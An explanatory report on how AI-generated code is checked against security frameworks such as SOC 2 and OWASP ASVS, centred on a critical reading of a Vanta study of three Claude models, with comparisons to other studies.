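# Checking AI-generated code against security standards

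## What security standards ask for and how code is checked

Software teams now use language models to write production code, including code that handles passwords and stores personal data. To judge whether that code is secure, customers, auditors and regulators usually turn to a framework, which is a published set of security requirements such as a law, a standard, a list of controls or a set of coding rules. A control is a safeguard that a framework calls for, such as encrypting stored data or logging access. Code conforms to a framework when it satisfies the requirements as someone has translated them into checks. The result depends heavily on that translation because many frameworks contain little that can be compared directly with source code.

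### Kinds of framework

The most abstract frameworks set objectives for a whole organisation. SOC 2 is an American framework for companies that hold other people's data. An auditor examines the company against a list called the Trust Services Criteria and writes a report giving an opinion. People speak of "SOC 2 certification", but strictly the report is not a certification, which is a third party's formal statement that an organisation or product meets a framework. ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, does lead to a certificate. Neither framework prescribes technical measures. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study from Vanta, which sells compliance software, points out that there is therefore no official checklist for SOC 2 code, so any tool that reports a SOC 2 percentage is using its own checklist.

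Much of SOC 2 also can't be checked by reading code. The criteria on risk assessment, physical access, incident response, vendor management and recovery testing concern what people do. For example, a program's code doesn't show whether the company has ever practiced restoring a backup. Reviewers can still check the code for password hashing, encryption settings and logging calls.

Other frameworks describe how to develop software. The *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) from NIST, the US standards agency, sorts its practices into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. Only the third group leaves much evidence in the source code. NIST says it does not intend the SSDF as a checklist, and the examples it gives for each task are optional. The latest final version is 1.1, and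 NIST released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025.

The main standard a tester can apply to a program is the *Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) maintains it as an open standard for web applications, to be used for measuring their security, guiding developers and writing security requirements into contracts. Its requirements are numbered. Requirement 1.2.5, for example, covers attacks that insert operating-system commands into a program's input, and lists the defences a tester should look for. Version 5.0.0, released in May 2025, has 345 requirements in 17 chapters, according to zer0-kr's *OWASP ASVS v5.0*.

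The requirements fall into three levels, and each level includes the ones below it. Level 1 has about 70 requirements, Level 2 adds about 175 and Level 3 adds about 100. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* describes Level 1 as a baseline for any web application, Level 2 as suitable for most business applications with sensitive data, and Level 3 as suitable for places like banks and hospitals. *What's New in ASVS 5.0*, an account of the changes by the software firm SoftwareMill, says the old Level 1 had 131 controls, chosen so that a tester could cover them all from outside without seeing the code, and that many teams gave up before reaching that level. Version 5.0 no longer chooses Level 1 controls on this basis and states that outside testing alone is insufficient.

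A reviewer can judge a good deal of ASVS from source code, and more than in earlier versions. In *What's New in ASVS v5*, Yardeni (2026), a member of the group that maintains the standard, describes a deliberate move to "properties over process", in which the group dropped architectural requirements to concentrate on properties of the application itself. Some documentation requirements remain. For example, requirement 11.1.1 requires a documented policy on managing cryptographic keys, and a reviewer can't confirm from source code that one exists.

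OWASP's better-known document, the Top 10, lists the most common risks to web applications. Yardeni lists it among "awareness documents", which seems right, since its entries are broad categories such as "Cryptographic Failures" and a program can't really pass or fail a category. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a much more detailed public catalogue of types of flaw, each with a number that scanners and researchers use to refer to it. ASVS used to map its requirements to CWE numbers, but version 5.0 dropped the mappings because many of them were inexact.

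Coding rules apply most directly to the text of a program. MISRA C, from the motor industry, and CERT C, from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, list constructions to avoid in C, where small mistakes can corrupt memory. A tool can enforce many of these rules from source code alone, such as MISRA's ban on functions that call themselves. Others are harder to enforce, such as the rule that a variable must have a value before the program reads it, because whether this holds depends on which paths the program takes. A program could also obey every rule and still give any file to any caller, because rules about C don't cover who may read a file, which depends on the application and its users.

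### One requirement, from its wording to an attack

Most of these frameworks cover password storage, so it is a convenient requirement to trace from the standards to the checks on code. A well-built program never stores the password itself. It stores the output of a hash function, which cannot feasibly be reversed, then repeats the computation at each login and compares the results.

SOC 2 covers password storage under criterion CC6.1, on logical access, which also covers encryption and the protection of keys. ASVS is much more specific. Version 4.0 asked for passwords to be salted and stored in a form "resistant to offline attacks" (a salt is a random value, different for each user, that the program mixes in before hashing). The current requirement, 11.4.2 in the cryptography chapter (V11), calls for an approved, computationally intensive password-hashing function with settings that follow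 current guidance. Specific settings are in a separate document, the Password Storage Cheat Sheet, which recommends Argon2id as the first option, with at least 19 MiB of memory and two passes.

Requirement 11.4.2 belongs to Level 2. Level 1 bans the broken hash function MD5, but a program that stores passwords using a single quick round of SHA-256 would still meet its one hashing requirement, even though SHA-256 is a sound general-purpose hash that works poorly for passwords. Readers therefore can learn little about a program's password storage from a claim that it conforms to ASVS unless the claim includes the level.

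Next, somebody turns the requirement into a rubric item, which is a single yes-or-no check. The Vanta study's item reads "bcrypt/argon2 hashing". *Store hashed passwords*, from the security vendor Fluid Attacks, calls for secure hash algorithms "such as" PBKDF2 and bcrypt. Both name the function but leave out its settings. This is a serious omission because the settings determine how slow the function is, and it is meant to be slow. The problem with Network Perspective's *Password storage and account recovery resist offline cracking and account takeover* is that it gives one verdict for the hash, reset tokens and account recovery together. Its instruction to report low confidence when most of the real login system is outside the code under review is sensible, and more rubrics could copy it.

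The simplest scanner patterns search the text for names, treating `bcrypt` as good and `sha256` as bad, and cannot tell what the program is hashing. Vanta's pattern scorer flagged SHA-256 in a file that used it appropriately, to protect a long random session token. The same file hashed its passwords with scrypt, a proper password hash. A search for `bcrypt` would also wrongly pass a file that imports it but never calls it.

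According to the catalogue entry reproduced in the University of Bamberg's *CWE 916*, an attacker who obtains stored password hashes, perhaps through a flaw in a database query, can copy them and test guesses elsewhere without time pressure. Login limits no longer apply, so the only remaining protections are the amount of computation each guess requires and the strength of the password.

*Minimum Password Settings* defines good settings as those that allow fewer than 10,000 guesses a second on one high-end graphics card, and it sets a minimum of 600,000 rounds for PBKDF2 with SHA-256. The table assumes a password of eight random lower-case letters, the minimum length under ASVS, which has about 209 billion possibilities. The remaining figures are calculated from these by division.

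| Storage method | Result on an item that only names approved functions | Guesses per second, roughly | Time to try every possibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round of SHA-256 | Fail | 6 billion | 35 seconds |
| PBKDF2, 1,000 rounds | Pass | 6 million | 10 hours |
| PBKDF2, 600,000 rounds | Pass | 10,000 | 8 months |

The rubric item gives the second and third rows the same mark. The attacker would notice a factor of 600.

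Even the third row assumes a random password, and people do not choose random passwords. IBM's *How not to store passwords* describes a set of SHA-1 hashes from 1.2 million accounts in which 7,777 users had chosen "123456". Identical hashes revealed which users shared a password. Salting would have prevented that, but no hash setting protects "123456" from an attacker who tries the most popular passwords first. Code can fully meet the storage requirement and still leave those users exposed, and meeting it does not show how the hashes leaked.

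### Methods of checking

Static analysis means examining code without running it, using a tool called a static analyser or scanner. These tools range from text searches like the one above to programs that parse the code and trace how data moves through it. Static analysis takes little effort to run and covers every file, including code that rarely runs. It is less reliable when a problem depends on values that exist only at run time or on anything outside the files.

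Tests of the running program observe behaviour directly, but only the behaviour that somebody thought to trigger. Yardeni gives the example of a login service in Go that should allow five attempts at a one-time code. In the first version, a test got 47 of 50 simultaneous attempts past the limit, and Go's race detector, a tool that watches for unsafe simultaneous access to memory, reported eight faults. With a thread-safe data structure swapped in, the detector reported no faults and the test passed. This change met requirement 15.4.1, on safe access to shared data, but not requirement 15.4.2, which requires the check and the action to happen as one operation. The limiter still read the count in one step and updated it in another, so two attempts could get through on the same count.

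Human reviewers can consider what a program is for, so they can recognize legitimate exceptions to a rule. The SEI's guideline on hashing passwords, for example, makes an exception for password managers, which have to return the original password. A scanner without that context would report a violation. Reviewers are slow and expensive, though, so they tend to look where a tool has already flagged a problem.

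A model judge is a language model that grades code or test results, typically against a written rubric. It can trace a setting passed through a variable or recognise an unusual but sound design, and it costs much less than an expert. It can also pass insecure code or fail secure code, so a study that relies on one needs to compare its verdicts with human verdicts on the same items.

An exploit test is an attack run against the working program to see whether it succeeds. A successful attack is about the strongest evidence possible of a vulnerability, but a failed one is weaker evidence of security, since it shows only that this attack, run this way, did not work.

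All of these methods can make two kinds of error. A false pass occurs when a check reports that the code meets a requirement, or has no flaw, and that is untrue. The race detector's lack of warnings is a false pass if somebody takes it as proof that the limiter works. A false fail occurs when a check reports a violation but the code meets the requirement, as with the flag on the session token. Developers find false fails quickly because they have to deal with them, but false passes create no work, and a reviewer who reads only the failures will never see one.

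### The conformance score and what it averages away

Most studies of conformance boil their findings down to one number:

**conformance score = rubric items satisfied ÷ rubric items checked × 100%**

The formula treats all items as equal. In an invented example, a letting agency asks a model for a web service where tenants upload passports and payslips, and a reviewer checks the code against a rubric of 15 items. The code meets 14 of them: it hashes passwords properly, encrypts traffic, encrypts stored files, limits upload size, accepts only certain file types, verifies file contents, gives files server-generated names, keeps personal data out of the logs, records each access, deletes old documents, makes backups, pins its dependencies, contains no hard-coded secrets and has debug mode switched off. It fails the remaining item because it doesn't check who may download a file.

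The score is 14 ÷ 15, or 93%. Suppose the service has an address where office staff can download all stored documents in one archive. Anyone who finds the address can send one request and receive every tenant's passport. Encrypted storage doesn't prevent this, because the service decrypts the files before sending them. The encrypted connection only protects the archive in transit, and the access log only records the download.

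A second version of the service might have the download check but lack five of the other items, say the size limit, content verification, deletion, backups and pinned dependencies. It scores 67%, yet it refuses that request. Even if the download check counts five times as much as any other item, the first version still scores 14 out of 19, or 74%. The reviewer needs a condition that the code must meet whatever else it does, and an average cannot express that.

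By zer0-kr's count, only 13 of the 345 ASVS requirements are in the chapter on authorization, which governs who may do what. An application could fail all 13 and still meet 96% of the requirements.

The score also depends on how the reviewer treats items that don't apply. If an item concerns cookies and a service sets none, the reviewer can count the item as failed, count it as passed or leave it out. On a 15-item rubric, a service that meets every other item scores 93% if this one counts as failed and 100% otherwise.

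Early research on AI-written code used a different measure, the share of outputs that contained a known weakness. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, then a new code-completion tool, on programming scenarios relevant to security. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* cites their finding that roughly 40% of the completions contained such a weakness. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later gave five models prompts likely to produce insecure code and found bugs in almost half of the snippets. Both figures come from older models and prompts chosen to cause trouble, so they are out of date and don't show how often those models wrote insecure code in ordinary use.

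Tests of this kind look for a wrong line, such as a query built from raw user input, but a missing control may not leave one. If a program never records who opened a document, each statement in it can be correct, it will pass its functional tests, and a benchmark built around particular CWE entries will find no flaw. The catalogue does have entries for missing controls, such as CWE-862 (missing authorization), but a tester can apply them only after deciding that the program should have the control. A tester can't learn from the letting agency's code that tenants' passports are private. That requirement has to come from outside the code, and a framework supplies it.

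## SOC 2 controls in code written by three Claude models

Vanta's *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (August 2026) tests which SOC 2 controls a language model builds into code when the request doesn't mention security. It also measures how many more the model builds in when one extra sentence mentions SOC 2.

Vanta has a commercial interest in the study's results. It sells compliance software, and in the study it recommends an instruction file for coding agents that it generates from an organisation's SOC 2 controls. It is also piloting a plugin that lets customers' coding agents fix failing compliance tests. All three models in the study come from Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Vanta streamlines compliance remediation with Claude* presents Vanta as a customer that uses Claude in its product. Vanta says no model vendor had a role in the study. It published the prompts, the rubrics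 and all of the generated code, so readers can rescore the code themselves.

### Design

The models are Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, all flagship models when Vanta tested them. Each model worked on four tasks:

- a Python command-line tool that uploads files to S3, the file-storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which keeps files in containers called buckets
- a login service
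- a database on RDS, AWS's managed database service, written in Terraform, a language in which developers declare the cloud resources they want and a tool then creates them
- a web handler that accepts uploaded documents along with the user's name and email address

Each model did each task twice, for a total of 24 programs. The first prompt described only the task. The second repeated it word for word and added a sentence stating that the data was sensitive and that the code was subject to SOC 2, without naming any individual control. Because Vanta ran no version that mentioned only the sensitive data, the study can't separate the effect of naming the standard from the effect of saying that the data was sensitive.

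The neutral prompt is probably close to what many developers type. An interview study, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), found that engineers left security out of their first prompts even when they could name the common types of vulnerability. They expected to deal with security in review.

Before generating any code, Vanta wrote a rubric of 12 to 15 items for each task, each tied to one of the Trust Services Criteria. For example, criterion CC6.7, on protecting data in transmission, becomes a rule that the bucket must refuse unencrypted connections. Criterion A1.2, on recovery, becomes a backup period for the database. An item passes if the code contains the control, whether or not the control works. Nobody ran the programs, created the database or sent a request to the web services.

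Opus 5 came out after Vanta had collected the first 16 programs, and Vanta added it 20 days later under slightly different conditions. The context that launched the Opus 5 sessions contained the rubrics, so Vanta can't rule out that some of their content reached the model. It keeps the Opus 5 results separate from the rest.

### Scores with and without the sentence

Each cell below shows the conformance score under the neutral prompt, then the score with the SOC 2 sentence. Vanta gives the number of items for the login and S3 tasks, and the numbers for the other two tasks can be derived from its percentages.

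| Task | Items | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login service | 14 | 86% → 86% | 79% → 86% | 86% → 89% |
| Terraform database | 13 | 77% → 100% | 77% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Upload handler | 12 | 50% → 92% | 50% → 100% | 75% → 100% |
| S3 upload tool | 15 | 47% → 87% | 47% → 93% | 50% → 100% |

Scores range from 47% to 88% unprompted and from 86% to 100% with the sentence. Adding the sentence gave the S3 tools access logging, file versioning and a policy that refuses unencrypted connections. It gave the database modules a customer-managed encryption key and made encrypted connections mandatory. The upload handlers began to encrypt stored files, check that a file's contents match its type and require an access token for each document.

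Vanta's headline claim is that the sentence raised scores by "23 to 50 points", but four of the twelve comparisons in its own tables fall below that range. Login code gained an average of 4 points for the two older models and 3 points for Opus 5. Fable 5's login service scored 12 out of 14 items with and without the sentence. Opus 5's database module gained 12 points. Vanta also writes that the sentence raised the score in all eight comparisons for the older models, but it raised seven. A fairer summary would be 0 to 50 points, with most of the benefit on the S3 and upload tasks.

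Login code's high starting scores don't fully explain its small gains. Under the neutral prompt, the older models' database modules lacked three items each, and all three appeared when the prompt included the sentence. Their login services lacked two or three, and at most one of those appeared with the sentence.

Every login service from the older models failed two items, a hook for multi-factor authentication (MFA) and security flags on cookies. The services identified users by tokens that the client sends with each request and didn't set any cookies, so the cookie item arguably didn't apply, but Vanta counted it as failed. If that item is excluded, MFA is the only missing control behind the apparent ceiling at 86%. Excluding the item also raises Opus 5's directed score from 89% to 96%.

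The login scores also don't match Vanta's description of its rubric. Vanta reports that no login service offered a way to close an account, and it gives account closure as an example of a rubric item under criterion CC6.2. But a service that lacked account closure, MFA and cookie flags could have scored at most 11 out of 14, and Fable 5 scored 12, so account closure can't have counted towards the published scores. Opus 5's scores include half marks, such as 12.5 out of 14, although Vanta describes the items as yes-or-no.

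Vanta's conclusion that the choice of model mattered least is fair for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which were never more than one item apart, but not for Opus 5. Its unprompted upload handler scored 25 points above the older models' handlers, and the sentence added another 25. On the S3 tool, the weakest task, Opus 5 moved only from 47% to 50%, although Vanta describes it as improving on the two weakest tasks.

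### Controls that come with the code

Before running the database and upload tasks, Vanta registered its predictions that the models would do well on application code and badly on infrastructure, and that they would score 40 to 60% on the database module. Both older models scored 77% on that module, 30 points higher than on the S3 tool, a Python script that does comparable work. Vanta then proposed a different explanation, that models include a control when it is part of how people normally write that kind of code.

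Password hashing is the clearest case, since almost every published example of a login endpoint has it. Terraform's database resource has `storage_encrypted`, `backup_retention_period` and `deletion_protection` in the same block as the database's name and size, so a model comes across them when it fills in the block. The S3 tool is different because calls to `create_bucket` and `upload_file` in AWS's Python library finish the job, and hardening the bucket takes four more calls. They aren't part of the request, and the program works just as well without them.

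This explanation is plausible, but Vanta arrived at it after seeing four results and presents it as a hypothesis. Opus 5 had the same task and coding conventions as the older models but included three more controls in its upload handler, so something about the model's training must matter too.

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, provide some outside evidence. They had seven models write Terraform for storage, encryption keys and networks, and checked the results with the scanners Checkov and Trivy. When the prompt didn't mention security, almost nothing passed either scanner. Claude Opus 4, the best performer, passed Trivy 4 times out of 134 and never passed Checkov.

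This is compatible with the good Terraform scores in Vanta's study, because a configuration fails Checkov if it fails a single check, whereas Vanta gave credit for each item. The most common failures also fit Vanta's explanation: missing event notifications on buckets (583 failures), missing copies in a second region (534) and missing network traffic logs (229). In Terraform, a developer has to add each of these as a separate resource, and the bucket or network works without it. Models may therefore include a control because its setting sits inside a block they have to write anyway, rather than because they are writing Terraform.

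### The storage score and AWS's own defaults

Both older models scored 7 out of 15 on the S3 tool under the neutral prompt. Two of the eight failures were for not turning on default encryption and not blocking public access to the bucket, but AWS already does both.

AWS's *Setting default server-side encryption behavior for Amazon S3 buckets* explains that S3 has automatically encrypted every new upload since 5 January 2023. AWS's *Heads-Up* adds that new buckets have blocked public access by default since April 2023, including those that programs create through AWS's libraries. A bucket made by one of these tools would therefore be encrypted and closed to the public even though the code mentions neither setting.

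Vanta works out the effect of crediting both items:

- items present in the code: 7 ÷ 15 = 47%
- items present or supplied by AWS: 9 ÷ 15 = 60%

The gap between the S3 tool and the database module shrinks from 30 points to 17. The older models met 13 and 14 items with the SOC 2 sentence, so if those programs already included both settings, the average gain from the sentence also falls, from 43 points to 30. Vanta explains the correction to the baseline but leaves the original figures in its headline.

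Both scores are valid, since 47% describes what the model wrote and 60% is closer to what would happen to the data. The credit for encryption is justified because AWS encrypts every bucket. The credit for blocking public access is justified only for buckets created since the change, so a tool that uploads into an older bucket should not get it. Setting the block explicitly also has some value, because an administrator can remove the default block and the tool would then restore it.

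SOC 2 doesn't settle which reading is right. Its criteria come from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, which adds more detailed "points of focus". Under the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), a company's management may adapt these points or choose others, and nobody has to assess whether the company addresses each one. An auditor could reasonably accept AWS's default as the control, and another could ask for the company's own encryption key, which the default doesn't provide.

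The choice of checks can change a score by much more than 13 points. When Vargas and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 detailed security instructions, 92.5% of its configurations passed Trivy and 23.1% passed Checkov. They counted a configuration as passing Trivy if the scanner found no problem of medium severity or above, and as passing Checkov only if it satisfied every rule, including the one on event notifications.

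AWS's change also shows that people can improve the security of generated code without changing the model or the prompt. An upload tool written in 2022 now gets two more protections when it runs unchanged on a new bucket. Vanta suggests that companies do the same on a smaller scale by giving developers and models an in-house function that creates buckets already encrypted, private and logged. It considers this more reliable than an instruction, which a model can stop following in a long session, but it hasn't tested the idea.

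### Defects that the first list missed

Besides the required controls, Vanta kept a list of insecure practices that the code should not contain. The list initially had four entries: opening a bucket to the public, storing passwords in plain text or with a weak hash, writing a credential into the code, and logging personal data. Vanta found none of these in the first 16 programs. Its pattern scorer raised ten flags, all of them false positives.

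Vanta suspected that the list was too short. Fifteen days later it added five more types of insecure act, including leaving debug mode on and letting users fetch other people's files, and went through the same 16 programs again. This time it found three serious defects:

- Fable 5's upload handler ran with `debug=True`. In Flask, the Python web framework it used, this switches on a debugger that offers a Python console in the browser when a request crashes. Anyone who gets into the console can run code on the server.
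- The same handler let anyone download a stored document, without checking who was asking.
- Opus 4.8's upload handler had the same open download, plus an address, `/profiles`, that returned the name and email of every user.

The first defect is a little less certain than Vanta's phrase "remote code execution" suggests, because the debugger normally requires a PIN to open the console and Vanta didn't try to bypass the PIN. An attacker would need no special skill to exploit the other two.

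Vanta writes that three of the 16 "neutral-prompt generations" were vulnerable. Only eight of those 16 programs came from the neutral prompt, and the first two defects are in the same program, so the correct count is two out of eight. Those two were the only upload handlers among the eight. This is a worse result for the older models, since both left stored documents open on the only task that involved documents. None of the three defects appeared in the versions written with the SOC 2 sentence or in Opus 5's upload handler.

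None of the defects lowered a conformance score either. The scores for the two older models in the table add up to 169 items, the total Vanta recorded before it extended the list. Fable 5's upload handler would have scored the same 50% without the debugger or the open download.

Vanta discloses that it chose the extra types after reading the code. It took them from its own rules for coding agents because the SOC 2 criteria are too general to supply them. For example, criterion CC6.3 requires companies to restrict access by role but doesn't mention download addresses. The three defects show that such flaws occur, but not how often. The first result also shows that a scan that finds nothing rules out only the types of flaw it checked for.

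Some programs passed a check but still had the risk it was meant to prevent. All six database modules followed the rule against writing the master password into the code. But two of them had Terraform generate a random password, which Terraform stores in plain text in its state file, the record of what it has built. Anyone who can read that file can read the password. The other four had RDS create and store the password, so Terraform never received it.

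Opus 4.8's upload handler scored 100% with the SOC 2 sentence, but it specified a version of the python-multipart library that has a published vulnerability. Vanta lists "no known-vulnerable dependency" among its example items, so that item apparently didn't count toward the score either.

The models avoided some mistakes that Vanta had expected. Vanta had given roughly even odds that at least one of the six upload handlers would log a user's email address, but none did. None allowed path traversal either, an attack in which a file name such as `../../config` makes a program write outside the upload folder.

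### Three graders for the same code

Vanta graded the first 16 programs in three ways, with 216 judgments per grader. The pattern scorer, a simple text search, passed 157 items. A model judge, given the code and the rubric but not the prompt or the name of the model that wrote the code, passed 172. A human check, which Vanta treats as the correct answer, passed 169.

The pattern scorer and the model judge disagreed on 27 items. The full breakdown follows from the totals:

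| | Model judge: pass | Model judge: fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern scorer: pass | 151 | 6 |
| Pattern scorer: fail | 21 | 38 |

They agreed on 189 of 216 items, or 87.5%. That sounds high, but two graders who both pass most items will often agree by luck. Given how many items each one passed, chance alone would produce agreement on about 63.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

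**kappa = (87.5 − 63.5) ÷ (100 − 63.5) ≈ 0.658**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.658 is decent, but too low for a company to swap one grader for the other without checking what changes.

Vanta's reviewers checked every item that the pattern scorer failed, but they checked items it passed only where the model judge disagreed. No person independently checked the 151 items (70% of the total) that both automatic graders passed, so if both graders made the same mistake, it is still in the published scores. Vanta acknowledges this gap and plans a full human review. The model judge also may not have been fully blind, because code written for a SOC 2 prompt may mention SOC 2 in its comments.

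Most of the pattern scorer's errors were false fails, often triggered by good engineering practices. One database module contained the line `backup_retention_period = var.backup_retention_days`. The variable, defined elsewhere in the module, defaulted to 30 days, and a validation rule rejected anything below 7. This is better than typing a number into the line, because the company can change the period without going below the minimum. The scorer failed the item because the equals sign was followed by a variable name instead of a number. It also flagged a rule that rejected connections from the whole internet, because the rule contained the address range it rejected, `0.0.0.0/0`.

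The most instructive false pass came from Opus 5's database module, which wasn't among the 216 judgments. AWS can save a final copy of an RDS database, called a snapshot, before deleting it. The rubric forbids `skip_final_snapshot = true`, which turns this off. Opus 5 wrote `skip_final_snapshot = local.skip_final_snapshot`, and defined that value about 270 lines earlier as `!local.is_prod`, meaning "true unless this is production". The module's environment setting defaults to "dev", so the value is true by default, and deleting the database then permanently destroys the data. The scorer searched for the literal text `= true`, didn't find it and passed the item.

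Many teams would want this behaviour for a test database, and Opus 5 documented it. The risk is that somebody deploys the module without changing the default and then puts real data in the database. Vanta noticed the problem only because it also checked the items that the scorer had passed, which it did for Opus 5 but not for the other two models.

Both errors happened because the scorer reads the text of a setting and can't work out its value. The `plan` command calculates the values before Terraform builds anything, so a check on the plan would have found 30 days in the first case and `true` in the second. Vanta built a crude scorer on purpose and didn't test commercial products, so its figures don't show how often those products make the same mistakes. A later section, "Code that passes scanners and fails under attack", covers studies that measured real scanners.

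### Safeguards between the code and production

Vanta scored the code as the models wrote it, but many companies have other controls the code must pass before it goes live. AWS customers can set account-wide rules that block certain requests, whoever makes them. Other tools inspect a Terraform plan and stop it if it breaks company policy. If such a rule or policy forbids unencrypted databases, a module that leaves out encryption fails before the database is created. Auditors call this kind of safeguard a compensating control because it makes up for one missing elsewhere.

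These safeguards work well for configuration but poorly for application code. A rule on the AWS account can prevent a public bucket but not the open download in the upload handlers, because the handler is allowed to read the files and no cloud setting records which user owns which document. Such a rule can't prevent the debugger defect either. Of the four defects that Vanta found, only the missing snapshot is a setting that a plan check could block, and the pattern scorer passed it.

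The older models scored 47% on the S3 tool and 50% on the upload handler, but the upload handler's failures would be more serious in a well-run AWS account. There, the platform would make up for some of what the S3 tool left out, while the upload handler would still give any stored document to anyone who requested it.

### Repeat runs, other models and existing projects

Vanta generated each program only once, and models produce different code each time, so a difference of one or two items could be due to chance. The gains of three to seven and a half items on the S3 and upload tasks would probably appear again in a repeat, though the exact percentages might change. Vanta has committed to generating each program three times and trying other wordings of the sentence. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply.

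The closest comparison is a much larger experiment by Andročec (2026), *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, each built 100 web applications from a plain prompt and again with a paragraph on security added. The paragraph asked for OWASP Top 10 best practices and named specific measures, such as password hashing and secure cookies. Scanners reported about 20 findings per application without the paragraph and 13 to 14 with it. After adjusting for differences between the applications, Andročec estimates a 35% reduction. The results were similar for both agents, so the benefit of asking for security isn't limited to Anthropic's models.

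Vargas and colleagues also found that general guidance on encryption, public access and secure connections raised the share of configurations that passed Trivy from under 5% to 76% for Claude Opus 4, 74% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The guidance made little difference for four small open models. Vanta tested only flagship models, so its results may not carry over to cheaper ones.

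Andročec found that the security paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications declared, from about 3 to more than 6, a side effect that Vanta's rubrics would probably have missed. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but serious warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. Much of the increase in warnings came from the agents' choice of library. To meet the password requirement, many JavaScript applications installed `bcrypt`, which brought in build tools with known vulnerabilities, while `bcryptjs` does the same hashing without them. The agents also added unnecessary features. Of 38 JavaScript applications with no user accounts, 36 declared a login or session package when the prompt included the paragraph, compared with 17 when it didn't.

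Andročec counted scanner findings and didn't confirm that any were exploitable. Most of the improvement was in things like missing security headers and cookie settings. Experiments that look for flaws in the code's logic have found smaller effects. In *Broken by Default* (2026), a general instruction to follow security best practices reduced the average share of vulnerable outputs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, across five mostly older models. Authentication and cryptography improved a little, and errors in memory allocation hardly changed. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that frontier models still wrote vulnerable code more than 13% of the time while passing functional tests, even when the prompt referred to the weaknesses under test.

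These results are compatible with Vanta's. A sentence about SOC 2 indicates that extra work is welcome, and a model capable of switching on access logging can then do so. The sentence doesn't help much with mistakes the model fails to detect. Vanta's rubrics mostly count controls like access logging, so they probably show the instruction at its most effective. Supplying detailed requirements is a stronger intervention, covered in "Giving the model the security requirements first".

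All of Vanta's programs started from an empty folder, whereas most professional work takes place in an existing project. Vanta suspects that this made its neutral scores too low, because a model in a mature project could copy the secure code around it. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the surrounding code matters. They removed 145 pieces of code with known vulnerabilities from 51 open-source projects, had six models rewrite the missing code and then attacked the result.

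When a model saw only the file it was working on, 12.6% of its attempts both worked and withstood the attack. A general reminder about security raised this to 13.9%, a gain smaller than the three points Yu and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. Showing the model the project's own safeguards and the route untrusted data takes through the code raised it to 24.8%. But adding one insecure example from the project increased the share of working, exploitable code by 6.3 points, even though the model could still see the safeguard.

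Vanta's suspicion may therefore hold for a well-kept project but not for a neglected one. Good neighbouring code also helps only if the model reads it, and in separate runs, coding agents came across the relevant safeguard in only 27 to 36% of attempts. Those tasks were much harder than Vanta's, so the percentages aren't comparable, but the results suggest that one sentence may achieve far less when a model is editing an old project than when it is starting a new one.

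Vanta's study also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether 47% is worse than an engineer would do on the same task. Shaw (*Compared to What?*, 2026) ran the same three scanners on 1,196 infrastructure files written by models and 634 written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per cloud resource. Part of this gap comes from the prompts. Of the 100 prompts, 52 asked for something insecure, such as an open port, and only 15 left security out, as Vanta's neutral prompt does. For prompts that left it out, the ratio was 4.0 by Shaw's classification and 2.5 when an outside auditor classified the same prompts. The human files came from three public repositories and included reference templates, which may be more careful than an engineer's everyday code.

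## Web applications scored against OWASP lists

Unlike Vanta, researchers who grade AI-generated web applications can start from OWASP's published lists. Most still write their own checks, and their percentages measure quite different things.

### A checklist for login systems

Dora, Lunkad and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of LLM-Generated Web Application Code*, asked five chatbots (GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3) to build a login system for an online shop in PHP and MySQL. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores are out of date. The prompts asked for secure code that follows industry practice, so the results don't show what the models did when a prompt didn't mention security.

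The team wrote a checklist of 48 parameters in six groups, based on the OWASP Top 10 and NIST guidance. Each parameter is in effect a yes-or-no question worth one point, such as whether the session cookie has a Secure flag. If the application lacked the feature a question depended on, the team marked the question "not applicable" and gave no point. The totals here are the sums of the published group scores.

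| Group (number of parameters) | Grok | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication (11) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Input validation (10) | 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Sessions (8) | 7 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Password storage (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Errors and logging (5) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| HTTP headers (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (48) | 20 (42%) | 17 (35%) | 16 (33%) | 13 (27%) | 11 (23%) |

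All five applications missed the same 23 parameters. Twelve of these concern HTTP headers, instructions a site sends to the browser, for example to refuse scripts from elsewhere. None of the applications offered MFA, showed a CAPTCHA after failed logins, flagged unusual login attempts or stored its logs securely. All five did use parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in an input field.

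The 23 misses come from fewer than 23 separate omissions. An application without MFA loses three points because the checklist also has items for the type of MFA and for backup codes. The 12 header parameters cover only six headers, and an application loses four points for a missing Content Security Policy. A web server can also add these headers, much as AWS encrypts a bucket regardless of the code, so the PHP files alone don't show which headers the live site would send. Without the header group, Grok's score rises from 42% to 56%.

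At least one parameter rewards making passwords expire, which NIST discourages, as Dora and colleagues themselves point out. A site that followed NIST's advice would lose a point.

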